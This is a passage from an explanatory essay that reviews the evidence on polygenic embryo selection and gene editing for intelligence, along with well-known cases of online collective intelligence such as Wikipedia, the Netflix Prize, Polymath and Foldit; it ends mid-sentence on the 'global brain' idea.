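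In an early study, *Genome-wide quantitative trait locus association scan of general cognitive ability*, Butcher, Davis and colleagues (2008) screened more than 500,000 variants in a sample of 7,000 seven-year-olds. To save money, they pooled the DNA of high scorers and of low scorers and compared the pools, then tested the 47 most promising variants individually in 3,195 children. Six appeared significant, but by late 2011 no genome-wide study had found an association with intelligence that met the strict significance threshold and replicated in new samples.

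Larger samples solved the problem. By 2018 researchers had combined data on 300,486 people, and *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci* reports 148 places in the genome linked to general cognitive function.

### How a polygenic score works

No single one of these variants is much use for prediction, but together they are. A polygenic score adds them up:

S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

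Here *x* is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and β is the effect of each copy, as estimated in a genome-wide study of other people. If three variants have effects of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, an embryo with 2, 1 and 0 copies scores 0.8, and one with 1, 1 and 2 copies scores 0.3. Real scores use thousands of variants or more.

The usual measure of a score's accuracy is R², the share of a trait's variance that it predicts. The score from the study of 300,486 people had an R² of 4.3 percent. Researchers improved on this by using data on education, which millions of people report on questionnaires, because many of the same variants affect education and intelligence. In 2018 James Lee and colleagues used data on the schooling of 1.1 million people to build a score that predicted 7 to 10 percent of the variance in cognitive performance.

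Those figures come from comparing unrelated people. Parents choosing an embryo are comparing siblings, and the scores predict differences between siblings less well, partly because they also pick up differences between families. Parents who pass on genes that favor education also tend to keep more books at home, which benefits all their children. Scores can also reflect ancestry, which siblings share.

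*Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* separated the effects of a child's own genes from those of the home in 4,968 sets of two parents and a child. If a variant matters only because of the home that parents provide, parents' variants should predict a child's IQ even when the child did not inherit them. With this effect accounted for, the child's genetic scores for education and for cognitive ability still predicted IQ, but significantly less well. A third score, for the personality and motivation that help people stay in school, had no clear direct effect on IQ. *Non-cognitive skills mediate education-related polygenic score associations with academic achievement across development* compared siblings and found that genetic scores also predicted school achievement less well.

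Accuracy also drops, often steeply, for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original sample, which has usually been European.

### Choosing the best of several embryos

In vitro fertilization (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read their DNA, calculate each embryo's score and implant the one with the highest score.

The variance of IQ is 15², and a genetic score with accuracy R² accounts for 15² × R² of it. Only half of that predicted variance occurs among embryos from the same parents, because they differ only in which half of each parent's DNA they received. The standard deviation of predicted IQ among the embryos is therefore 15 × √(R²/2).

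Next comes the advantage of picking the highest. If someone draws *n* numbers at random from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the largest will on average be some value i(*n*). It is about 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. Multiplying gives the average gain over a randomly chosen embryo:

Gain = i(*n*) × 15 × √(R²/2)

For ten embryos and a score with R² = 0.5, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.5, or about 11.5 points. With R² = 0.1, it is 1.54 × 15 × 0.224, or about 5 points.

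| Embryos | i(*n*) | Gain at R² = 0.043 | Gain at R² = 0.1 | Gain at R² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.1 | 10.9 | 24.3 |

Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, because each additional embryo is less likely to score higher than the best so far. The gain is also proportional to the correlation between score and IQ, which is the square root of R², the share of IQ variance the score explains. If that correlation were a third lower among siblings than among strangers, a gain of 5.2 points would fall to about 3.4.

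*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) made the idea well known by estimating that selecting the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by an average of 11.5 points. As the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) notes, the estimate assumes that predicted IQ varies among embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. This is equivalent to an R² of 0.5, which requires a score that captures about as much variation as common variants contribute, and nothing close to such a score existed.

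Five years later, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, calculated how much selecting embryos with the polygenic scores of the time could raise IQ. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men who had sat cognitive tests and simulated each pair's offspring. Their score had an R² of 4.3 percent. Choosing the best of ten simulated embryos gained about 3 points, and choosing the best of five, a typical number for one round of IVF, gained about 2.5.

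These papers use the same arithmetic but disagree about how accurate scores will become. An R² of 0.5 instead of 0.043 multiplies the gain by 3.4, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between 3 points and 11.5. Karavani and colleagues expected studies of 10 million people to raise the gain with ten embryos to about 7 points. They also cited evidence that more than half of the genetic variation in cognitive ability comes from rare variants, which the scores available in 2019 missed.

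The average gain from embryo selection is a poor guide to the result for a particular family. Karavani and colleagues considered an optimistic case in which parents choose among ten embryos using a genetic score that predicts 15 percent of the variance in IQ. The child's expected IQ rises from 100 to 106, but the 95 percent range is 88 to 125, and there is about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. They also tested the method on height, which genetic scores predict much more accurately, in 28 real families with about ten grown children each. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 families and was shorter than the family average in 5.

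IVF reduces the gain further. Some embryos fail to implant, miscarry or don't survive freezing, and parents then use a lower-ranked one. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, models these losses for two groups of real patients. With the scores available in 2016, the gain shrank from about 3 points to between 0.4 and 0.7. Parents who also want to avoid disease lose more, since the embryo with the best score for one trait rarely has the best score for another. Selecting equally for four unrelated traits halves the gain in each.

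None of this comes near the superhuman threshold. Raising an entire generation's average IQ by 5 points would still matter to a society, because the share of people above 145 would rise from about one in 740 to one in 260. But the ablest of them would not be far beyond the ablest people alive now. Even a 5-point gain would require nearly everyone to conceive by IVF.

### Repeating selection in the laboratory

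Selection becomes much more powerful if it can build on itself. Carl Shulman proposed a way to do this in 2009, now called iterated embryo selection, and he and Bostrom set it out in four steps in their 2014 paper:

1. Create a number of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, in six months or less.
3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
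4. Repeat until the changes add up to something large.

Iterated embryo selection might complete ten rounds in five years instead of two or three centuries, because no child is born until the end. Recombining the selected embryos' genes also brings together favorable variants that no single couple carries. Shulman and Bostrom estimate maximum gains of 65 IQ points after five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten, and 130 after ten rounds, if a genetic score explains half the variation in intelligence (R² = 0.5). Each round reduces the genetic variation available to the next, and a less predictive score would produce smaller gains from the start.

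Genetic selection and editing are the part of the biotechnology route that might reach superhuman intelligence. *SRG 4* summarizes Bostrom's view that genetic technologies could produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

The second step of iterated selection has not yet been achieved in humans. In 2016 Japanese researchers grew mouse eggs from stem cells entirely in the laboratory, and some of the eggs developed into healthy pups. This has been much harder with human cells. By 2018 a Japanese team had turned human stem cells into the early precursors of eggs, but these could not be fertilized.

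In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making eggs a different way. They moved the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg whose own nucleus they had removed, then made the egg discard half of its chromosomes. They produced 82 eggs this way and fertilized them. About 9 percent grew for six days, roughly when a clinic would transfer an embryo, but the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method might eventually help infertile couples. It would do little for iterated selection, because it uses up a donated egg for every egg it makes, while stem cells could supply an unlimited number.

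Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave 2033 as their median date for the first birth from stem-cell-derived sperm or eggs, according to *iterated embryo selection*. Iterated selection needs the process to work in every successive generation, not just once, and errors picked up in cell culture would accumulate along with the favorable variants.

Parents might also dislike that the child could be only distantly related to them, since avoiding inbreeding requires a large pool of donors. The philosopher Robert Sparrow called the technique "in vitro eugenics" in a 2013 paper of that name, because it amounts to deliberately breeding humans in a laboratory.

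### Editing many genes at once

Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so it would not depend on which genetic variants the parents carry. Branwen points out in *Embryo Editing* that selection has to score every embryo and loses most of its gain if the best one fails to implant, whereas editing could give every embryo roughly the same improvement.

Each edit would raise intelligence very little. By Chabris and colleagues' calculation, a common variant that explains 0.05 percent of the variance in intelligence is worth about 0.45 IQ points, and most of the variants found since have smaller effects. If an average edit added 0.2 points, gaining 15 points would take 75 successful edits, and gaining 100 would take 500.

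Many of those edits would also change the wrong DNA letter. Nearby stretches of DNA usually pass from parent to child together, so a variant can be a marker that predicts intelligence only because it is close to the variant that affects it. This hardly matters for choosing between embryos, because the two are nearly always inherited together. But editing the marker alone would not affect intelligence. If half of the chosen variants were only markers, making 75 useful edits would require 150 edits in total, and the other 75 would add risk without benefit.

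The best-known attempt to edit embryos for reproduction involved one gene. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. He hoped to make the twins resistant to HIV, but the edits did not reproduce the natural variant that protects against it. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

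Cutting DNA is risky in itself. In 2020 researchers at Columbia University tried to repair a mutation that causes blindness in human embryos. About half of the cuts went unrepaired, and the embryo often lost part or all of a chromosome as a result. Newer tools called base editors avoid much of this damage by changing one DNA letter without cutting through both strands. They can still alter the wrong place, or alter only some of an embryo's cells.

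Large numbers of edits are possible in animals. In 2023 the company eGenesis described pigs with 69 edits, intended as organ donors. But 59 of the edits disabled copies of the same viral sequence, so one design worked for all 59, whereas editing for intelligence would need a separate design for almost every site. The company also edited ordinary cells, selected the ones where the edits had worked and cloned pigs from them. Using the same method in humans would mean cloning a person, which nobody has shown to be safe.

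The most serious recent case for editing many genes concerns disease. In *Nature* in January 2025, the geneticist Peter Visscher and his co-authors calculated that changing about ten selected variants could greatly reduce a person's lifetime risk of conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and type 2 diabetes. They assumed that researchers would know the causal variants and be able to edit them safely, which they thought might take about three decades to achieve. Intelligence is a harder target than most of these diseases because more variants affect it, and each has a smaller effect.

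### Would the gains keep adding up?

A variant that raises intelligence may also have other effects. People with variants for higher IQ have a lower genetic risk of most psychiatric disorders, but Karavani and colleagues note that these people have a higher risk of autism and anorexia. They also note that breeding farm animals for growth or milk has given them serious health problems.

Branwen replies that this is a reason to select on a weighted combination of many traits, so that a safer embryo ranks above one with a high IQ score but a high risk of disease. That works for known side effects in a single round of selection, where the parents could have conceived any of the embryos naturally. It offers much less protection over ten rounds, since a side effect too small to notice in today's population could grow along with intelligence.

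The scores would also become less accurate with each round of selection. DNA recombines whenever sperm or eggs form, which separates some markers from the variants they stand for. Livestock breeders deal with this by measuring each new generation and updating their scores. In iterated selection nobody grows up between rounds, so there would be no new test results with which to update them. Larger studies that identify the causal variants would help, as would samples with more varied ancestry, because the markers differ between populations.

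The largest projected gains also assume that small genetic effects keep adding up far beyond the range researchers can observe. Within that range, the assumption works well. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found a linear relationship between score and ability, with no sign of leveling off even three standard deviations from the mean. But a gain of 130 IQ points is almost nine standard deviations. No one has ever lived with that combination of variants, and some of them may be redundant, in which case having them all would add little.

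Breeding provides the best answer to this worry about extrapolation. Canadian researchers raised chickens from a 1957 breeding line and a 2005 commercial breed on the same feed, and at eight weeks the modern birds weighed more than four times as much. Selection had pushed their weight far beyond their ancestors' range, mostly by accumulating small genetic effects. But the modern birds are also prone to leg and heart problems, which supports the skeptics' concern about side effects. Growth is also simpler than intelligence, and breeders could discard the failures, which nobody could do with children.

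Yudkowsky's evolutionary objection to simple, large enhancements applies less to small genetic changes. A variant worth a fifth of an IQ point barely affects how many descendants a person leaves, so natural selection may take a very long time to spread or remove it. Many small improvements are therefore still available. For the same reason, Bostrom was interested in what he called spell-checking, which would remove the rare, slightly harmful mutations that everybody carries.

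Large gains from iterated selection or editing look biologically possible, though the figure of 130 points is little more than a guess. Stopping after a modest number of rounds, near the top of the observed human range, would avoid the most uncertain extrapolation, and the resulting intelligence would be near the superhuman threshold rather than far beyond it.

### Screening, editing and the law in 2025 and 2026

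Only the weakest of these methods, embryo selection, is in use. The first baby from an embryo chosen by polygenic score was born in 2020, and by 2026 several American companies were selling such scores. Herasight, for example, offers predictions of IQ as well as height and longevity, according to *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026).

In September 2026 Nucleus said its new model could find a difference of 14 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Comparing the highest-scoring embryo with an average one is more useful, and halves the figure to about 7 points. The selection formula gives the same gain for an R² of 0.19, the accuracy the company reports between siblings after adjusting for the test's unreliability, so the claim depends on whether 0.19 is right. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo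 selection* uses 0.14 as the most that a score could explain within families, which would limit the gain to about 6 points. Adjusting for unreliable tests would raise that limit too, so the two figures may be closer than they look. But the company's figure implies that its score already explains most of the variance that any score could. The figure also comes from a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning, taken by people of European ancestry.

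A week before the launch, the National Advertising Division, which reviews advertising for American industry, recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify which embryo will be smartest. The company said it would appeal, according to Freedom Bunker. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening is unproven and that clinics should not use it yet. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, observes that the evidence still comes mostly from modeling rather than from children. Even the oldest of these children won't be able to take an adult intelligence test until the late 2030s.

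The law on embryo screening varies widely. When Karavani and colleagues surveyed it in 2019, the United States did not regulate which traits parents could select for. Much of Europe allowed embryo testing only for a high risk of a serious medical condition, Britain kept a list of permitted conditions, and China and Israel did not allow selection for traits.

Editing faces much stricter rules. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 96 countries with policies on editing embryos or reproductive cells. Of these, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, and none explicitly permitted it. Britain allows research on edited embryos for up to 14 days but forbids implanting them. In the United States, a clause in the Food and Drug Administration's funding has since 2015 stopped the agency from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited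 embryo. Congress must renew the clause with each year's budget, so it is easier to drop than an ordinary law.

Investors have nevertheless started to fund work on embryo editing. In 2025 Preventive, a company founded by the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington, announced about $30 million for research into whether embryo editing can be made safe. A second American company, Manhattan Genomics, set out to correct inherited diseases. Both said their purpose was to prevent disease. In May of that year, three organizations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on editing embryos for reproduction.

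## Did the Internet make groups of people more capable in the 2000s?

The Internet route would make a group more capable without changing anyone's brain, by letting many more people contribute and by combining their contributions better than a committee can. By 2011 enthusiasts could point to several online groups with striking results, but the strength of this evidence depends on what each group is compared with. A group that outperforms its own best member has gained ability from working together, while one that outperforms an expert institution may just have recruited better experts. Doing familiar work sooner or more cheaply is useful, but it doesn't make a group more intelligent.

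### Kasparov against the World

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated chess player, began a game on Microsoft's gaming site against anyone who wanted to vote. Four teenage coaches recommended replies to each of his moves, and voters had 18 hours to decide. They could support one of these replies or propose their own, and the move with the most votes was played, according to Microsoft's *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999).

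More than 50,000 people played together against Kasparov in an online chess game, and they lasted 62 moves over four months before resigning. Kasparov said he had spent more time analyzing this game than any other.

Voting alone could hardly have achieved this. In 1996 the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an online team that chose its moves by majority vote, and on one move against Kasparov 2.4 percent of the votes were for illegal moves. One coach, 15-year-old Irina Krush, was largely responsible for the difference. She kept a public tree of possible moves and replies, and added the best ideas and refutations from the game's forum and from stronger players who wrote to her. One of them, Alexander Khalifman, won a world championship during the game (Krush and Regan, 1999, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*). On move 10 Krush found a move that nobody had played in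 a recorded game, and it transformed the position. From then until move 50 the voters chose her recommendation every time.

Krush's rating was 300 to 400 points below Kasparov's. Under the chess rating formula, a player who is 350 points weaker should score 1/(1 + 10^(350/400)), or about 12 percent of the points. The team almost certainly played better than she would have alone. But slow games narrow such gaps, because everyone can consult books and move the pieces around while thinking, and both sides used computers. Kasparov had human advisers and read the team's forum. Nobody tried the most useful comparison, which would have been a few grandmasters with the same time and no crowd.

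Relying on one coordinator also had a drawback. On move 54 Krush recommended a pawn advance, and the voters agreed. Later computer analysis proved that this move turned a drawn position into a lost one, and that the moves the other three coaches preferred would have kept the draw.

### Wikipedia and Britannica

Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger's first online encyclopedia, Nupedia, put every article through seven stages of expert review and finished about two dozen in three years. Wikipedia, which they started in 2001, let anyone edit an article and published the edits immediately. By late 2005 it had added 3.7 million articles in 200 languages.

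In December 2005 *Nature* compared Wikipedia's science coverage with that of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. It sent experts 50 pairs of articles without saying which encyclopedia each article came from, and received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, about four and three per article respectively. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. Several reviewers also found the Wikipedia article they read confusing and badly organized.

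Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded that Nature retract its study. It complained that one reviewer had seen only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and that Nature had not checked its reviewers' claims. It added that even by Nature's figures Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies, so the two were hardly "close" in accuracy. Nature (2006) replied that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias, and that because reviewers didn't know which one they were reading, their mistakes should not favor either.

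The reply deals well with the unchecked claims. It also pointed out that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points, so at least 62 of Britannica's 123 inaccuracies would stand even if every objection was right. Wikipedia's total could be as much as 2.6 times Britannica's, but only if all 162 of its own inaccuracies were real. The study therefore shows that Wikipedia, written by volunteers, was somewhat less accurate on science than an expert institution, though it covered far more subjects and was updated much faster. It doesn't show that the group knew more than its best members. Wales himself told Nature that adding a researcher could improve an article hugely.

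Text stays on Wikipedia only as long as later editors leave it alone. *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) measured who had written the text that people read. Editors earned one point for each word they had added every time someone viewed the page, so ten surviving words on a page with 100 views earned 1,000 points. The most active 10 percent of editors had 86 percent of the points, and the top 0.1 percent, about 4,200 people, had 44 percent. Purdue University's *Wikipedia’s 1%* (2017) describes a study of every edit from the site's first ten years, which also found that about 1 percent of editors had written most of the content.

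The wider crowd still mattered because it supplied new editors and caught damage. Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated that editors repaired 42 percent of damage before more than one reader had seen it. But 11 percent lasted for over 100 views, and one false account of the actor Daniel Baldwin's life left his article without a proper introduction for months. In October 2006, about one page view in 150 showed a damaged article.

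### The Netflix Prize

Netflix offered a million dollars in October 2006 to anyone who could improve its predictions of how customers would rate films by 10 percent. Contestants received about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, and had to predict nearly three million more that Netflix kept secret. The measure was the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

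Netflix's own system for predicting film ratings had an error score of 0.9525, meaning its predictions were typically off by roughly that many stars. The contest's target was 0.8572, a 10 percent improvement. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reports that more than 50,000 people entered. In July 2009, a merger of three leading teams reached 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06 percent. Another alliance of many teams submitted an entry with the same score 20 minutes later and won nothing.

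In the Netflix Prize, the group did beat its best member. Early on, a contestant calling himself Simon Funk published a single method that improved on Netflix's system by about 6.3 percent. According to a Netflix account quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million*, the winner of the first yearly prize spent more than 2,000 hours combining 107 methods and reached 8.43 percent. Teams reached 10 percent only by blending many more methods.

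Blending works because different methods make partly different mistakes. If two methods have the same RMSE and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their predictions multiplies the RMSE by √((1 + ρ)/2). When ρ is 0.93, the RMSE falls by nearly 2 percent, which is about what Netflix found when it combined Funk's kind of method with a neural network. The gain is small because both methods miss the same unpredictable ratings, and each additional method helps less.

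Single methods also kept improving, and *The power of ensembles* (2014), written by someone who builds such systems, notes that the best of them were not far behind the best blend. FlowingData (2012) reported that Netflix adopted the two methods but not the winning entry, because the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. The prize had produced a real collective gain, but by then customers were mostly streaming films, and predicting star ratings mattered less.

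### A proof written in blog comments

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether "massively collaborative mathematics" was possible. He proposed to find an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had already proved with advanced methods. The theorem implies that on a noughts-and-crosses board three squares wide in every dimension, any set containing a fixed share of the squares, however small, must include a complete line once the board has enough dimensions.

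Gowers asked people to post small, half-formed ideas instead of working on them alone. Others could then spot mistakes or see uses that an idea's author had missed. Gowers wrote regular summaries, and participants kept a wiki of results. After 37 days, 27 people had written about 800 substantial comments, and Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved. The proof appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2012 under the name D. H. J. Polymath.

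The project worked fast, but it's harder to say whether the group did better than its best members could have. These included Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields Medalists, and either might have found the proof alone given more time. Although anyone could contribute, a handful of people did most of the work.

A later Polymath project allows a better comparison, because outsiders were working on the same problem. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. A Polymath group refined his method and lowered this bound to 4,680. James Maynard, working independently, then found a different approach that lowered it to 600, and the group used his approach to reach 246. The group was very good at improving the results from a known method, but the new ideas came from individuals.

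### Foldit

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, usually the one with the lowest energy. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had a program, Rosetta, that searched for such shapes, but it often got stuck when improvement required a large rearrangement. In 2008 Baker, Seth Cooper, Zoran Popović and their colleagues released Foldit, a game in which players pull and twist a protein on screen and earn a higher score by lowering its energy. Most players had little or no training in biochemistry.

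In *Nature* in 2010, Cooper and his colleagues compared Foldit players with Rosetta on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. The players' best models were better than the program's in five cases and about as good in three. For more than a decade, researchers had also failed to work out the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus related to HIV, even though they had X-ray data. In 2011 Cooper's team reported that Foldit players had taken three weeks to produce a model good enough to make sense of those data. Members of one group of players, the Contenders, had improved on each other's models in turn, so at least in this case the group's answer was better than any one player's.

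Foldit players could also save useful sequences of moves as small programs, called recipes, and share them. One of the most popular recipes resembled an unpublished method that Baker's laboratory had developed separately. But Foldit is weak evidence of what groups of people can do on their own, because players judged which shapes were worth trying and then relied on scores from the program Rosetta to check their choices.

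### Ten red balloons

On December 5, 2009, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, raised ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places across the country and offered $40,000 to the first team to find them all. A senior analyst at an American intelligence agency had reportedly called the task impossible by conventional methods. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found all ten in under nine hours.

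The MIT team recruited more than 4,000 people in about a day and a half. It promised $2,000 to the first person to report each balloon, $1,000 to whoever had invited that person, $500 to whoever had invited the inviter, and so on. The payments for each balloon would total less than $4,000 however long the chain, so the payments for all ten could never exceed the prize. When only finders are rewarded, people have a reason to keep quiet, because everyone they tell is a rival. Under MIT's scheme, telling a friend could only increase a person's chance of earning something.

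Many reports were mistaken or deliberately false, and the organizers had to check them against photographs, other sightings and the senders' locations. The network was clearly faster than any institution at this task, but its advantage was having thousands of observers, and the task didn't require solving any problem too hard for one person.

### Betting on elections

Prediction markets also use money to combine what people know. In the Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa has run since 1988, a contract might pay a dollar multiplied by a candidate's share of the vote. If it trades at 52 cents, the market's forecast is 52 percent. Anyone who expects a higher share has a reason to buy, which raises the price. Traders could invest up to $500 each.

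Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared these prices with 964 polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market was closer to the result 74 percent of the time, and its advantage was clearest more than 100 days before the vote. But a poll measures opinion on the day it is taken, and early leads usually shrink. Forecasters can adjust for that. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien did so in 2008 and found that the adjusted polls were more accurate than the market.

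Forecasts can also be combined without a market. In a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015, Pavel Atanasov and his colleagues asked some participants to trade in a prediction market and others to state probabilities in teams. The teams' forecasts were more accurate than the market prices once the researchers gave more weight to people with good records and corrected for excessive caution.

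### What the successful tasks had in common

People could work on each task in parts, check a contribution with much less effort than it took to produce, and add it to what others had done.

| Case | What people could do separately | How others could check it | How the parts came together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov game | Analyze one line of play | Look for a reply that refutes it | Krush's tree, then a vote |
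| Wikipedia | Write or correct a passage | Read it and look up the facts | Later editors keep or replace it |
| Netflix Prize | Build a prediction method | Score it on the secret ratings | A weighted average |
| Polymath | Try an idea or a special case | Follow the argument | Summaries and a wiki |
| Foldit | Reshape one part of a protein | The game's score, then X-ray data | Teammates build on a shared model |
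| Balloon contest | Watch one area | Photographs and other sightings | A list of ten places |

The chess game suggests how much checking matters. For most of the game, computers could help find the flaw in a bad suggestion. But in an ending with seven pieces left, the chess programs' advice became worthless, and the databases that solve simpler endings perfectly did not yet cover seven pieces. The forum and its strongest analysts lost the game in this ending, when they could no longer tell good moves from bad ones.

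Merging people's work is hardest when the parts depend on each other. One person can fix a wrong date on Wikipedia in seconds, but reorganizing an article requires its editors to agree. Ten people form 45 pairs who might disagree, and a hundred form 4,950. Kittur, Lee and Kraut point out in *Coordination in Collective Intelligence* that extra editors bring more resources but also require more coordination, so whether they help may depend on how closely the parts of the task are connected. This may be why Nature's reviewers complained about the structure of Wikipedia's articles even though the articles were respectably accurate. Wilkinson and Huberman did find, in *Assessing the value of cooperation in Wikipedia*, that more work generally goes with better articles, but good articles may also attract editors.

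These six groups are also famous because they succeeded. Benjamin Mako Hill studied eight early attempts at a collaborative online encyclopedia, and only Wikipedia attracted many contributors. A suitable task makes success possible, but most open projects still fail to recruit the few dedicated people who do much of the work.

### Where online groups did badly

In 2007 the publisher Penguin invited the public to write a novel, *A Million Penguins*, on a wiki. About 1,500 people registered and made more than 11,000 edits. They kept adding characters, the plot became incoherent, and one contributor repeatedly inserted references to bananas. A novel's chapters depend on one another, and there is no quick test of whether a change has made the book better.

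Groups also do badly when members copy each other. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people listen to unknown songs online and download the ones they liked. Some were placed in eight separate groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. The download counts partly reflected which songs had happened to get an early lead.

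Jan Lorenz and his colleagues studied the same problem in 2011 with questions that had right answers. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, for estimates such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some received no information, some saw the group's average, and some saw everyone's estimates.

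An average can be accurate even if no individual is. If three people guess 70, 90 and 140 and the right answer is 100, all of them are wrong but their average is exactly right. More generally:

(group average − truth)² = average of (each guess − truth)² − variance of the guesses

When the students could see other estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's average did not become more accurate. The formula implies that the typical student's estimate improved, because the variance fell while the group's error stayed about the same. But the group became a less reliable guide, because the range of estimates became less likely to surround the truth even as the students grew more confident.

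Discussion can still help online groups, and it was essential to the chess team and to Polymath. The students saw only numbers, with no reasons they could examine. Even numbers alone can help in some networks. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that group averages became more accurate when each person saw the estimates of a few neighbors and nobody was at the center of the network. People who were further from the truth tended to revise their answers more, which pulled the average toward it. When one person was at the center, the result depended on whether that person was right.

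Opening a group to anyone also lets in people who want it to fail. In 2011, DARPA followed the balloon contest with a challenge to reassemble shredded documents. One team, from the University of California, San Diego, opened its puzzle to the public, and an attacker repeatedly scrambled the pieces that volunteers had put together. Participation dropped and did not recover, and a small team using its own software won the challenge.

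### The same methods by 2026

Some of these forms of collaboration have grown a lot without becoming much more capable. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in May 2025 more than 143,000 people with five coaches drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, in a game that lasted six and a half weeks. They played a variant that shuffles the starting position of the pieces, which makes memorized openings useless. On move five, 35 percent voted for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and it fell 700 votes short of being chosen, according to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. Carlsen thought they played very soundly after that. The result was better than in 1999, but a cautious draw in one game is weak evidence that crowds have improved.

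Wikipedia's English edition passed seven million articles in 2025, and Britannica stopped printing its encyclopedia in 2012. But the number of active editors on the English edition peaked in 2007, then fell by about a third over the next several years before leveling off. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that page views by people had dropped about 8 percent in a year, partly because search engines and chatbots now answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's text. This decline could eventually reduce the number of new editors.

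Machines took over the task of predicting how proteins fold. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the structures in an international test with about the accuracy of laboratory experiments. Foldit's players had already begun to design new proteins instead, and in 2019 the project reported that 56 of the 146 designs it had tested in the laboratory folded into stable structures.

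Prediction markets have become a large business, but more money has not obviously made them more accurate. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 US campaign. On PredictIt, which limited how much each trader could invest, 93 percent of markets did better than chance, compared with 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket, where traders had staked far more. The sites offered different questions, so the comparison is imperfect.

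Mathematics has seen the clearest improvement in method. In September 2024 Tao invited volunteers to work out which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws imply which others, which made 22,028,942 questions. Automated methods settled the great majority, and people worked on the harder ones that remained. Contributors wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the first Polymath project, someone had to read each argument before the group could rely on it, which limited how many people could usefully join. With Lean, Tao could accept proofs from strangers, and the volunteers settled every question.

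## Could people joined by a network count as one superhuman intelligence?

The online groups of the 2000s each did one kind of work well, but superhuman intelligence has to be broad. Some writers went much further, arguing that people and computers connected by the Internet were becoming a single thinking being, whose abilities belong to the whole rather than to any member.

### Metaman and the global brain

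In his 1993 book *Metaman*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argued that humanity and its technology already form a superorganism, a living thing made of other living things, like an ant colony. He counted machines as part of it, just as shells and teeth are part of an animal. He argued that science, government and business act as its brain because together they monitor the world, interpret what they find and respond. Stock wrote that the superorganism already "thinks" and might eventually become conscious.

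The roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with most of this in *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, his review of the book. But he worried that if humanity is a single organism, a worldwide depression or some failure that nobody understands could damage all of it. He also doubted that people would stay useful to Metaman for long, because automation was already pushing them out of productive work.

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, proposed a way to make the network more intelligent. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, which he wrote in 2000, starts from the rule that a connection in the brain strengthens when two neurons fire in close succession. Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen applied the rule to web pages:

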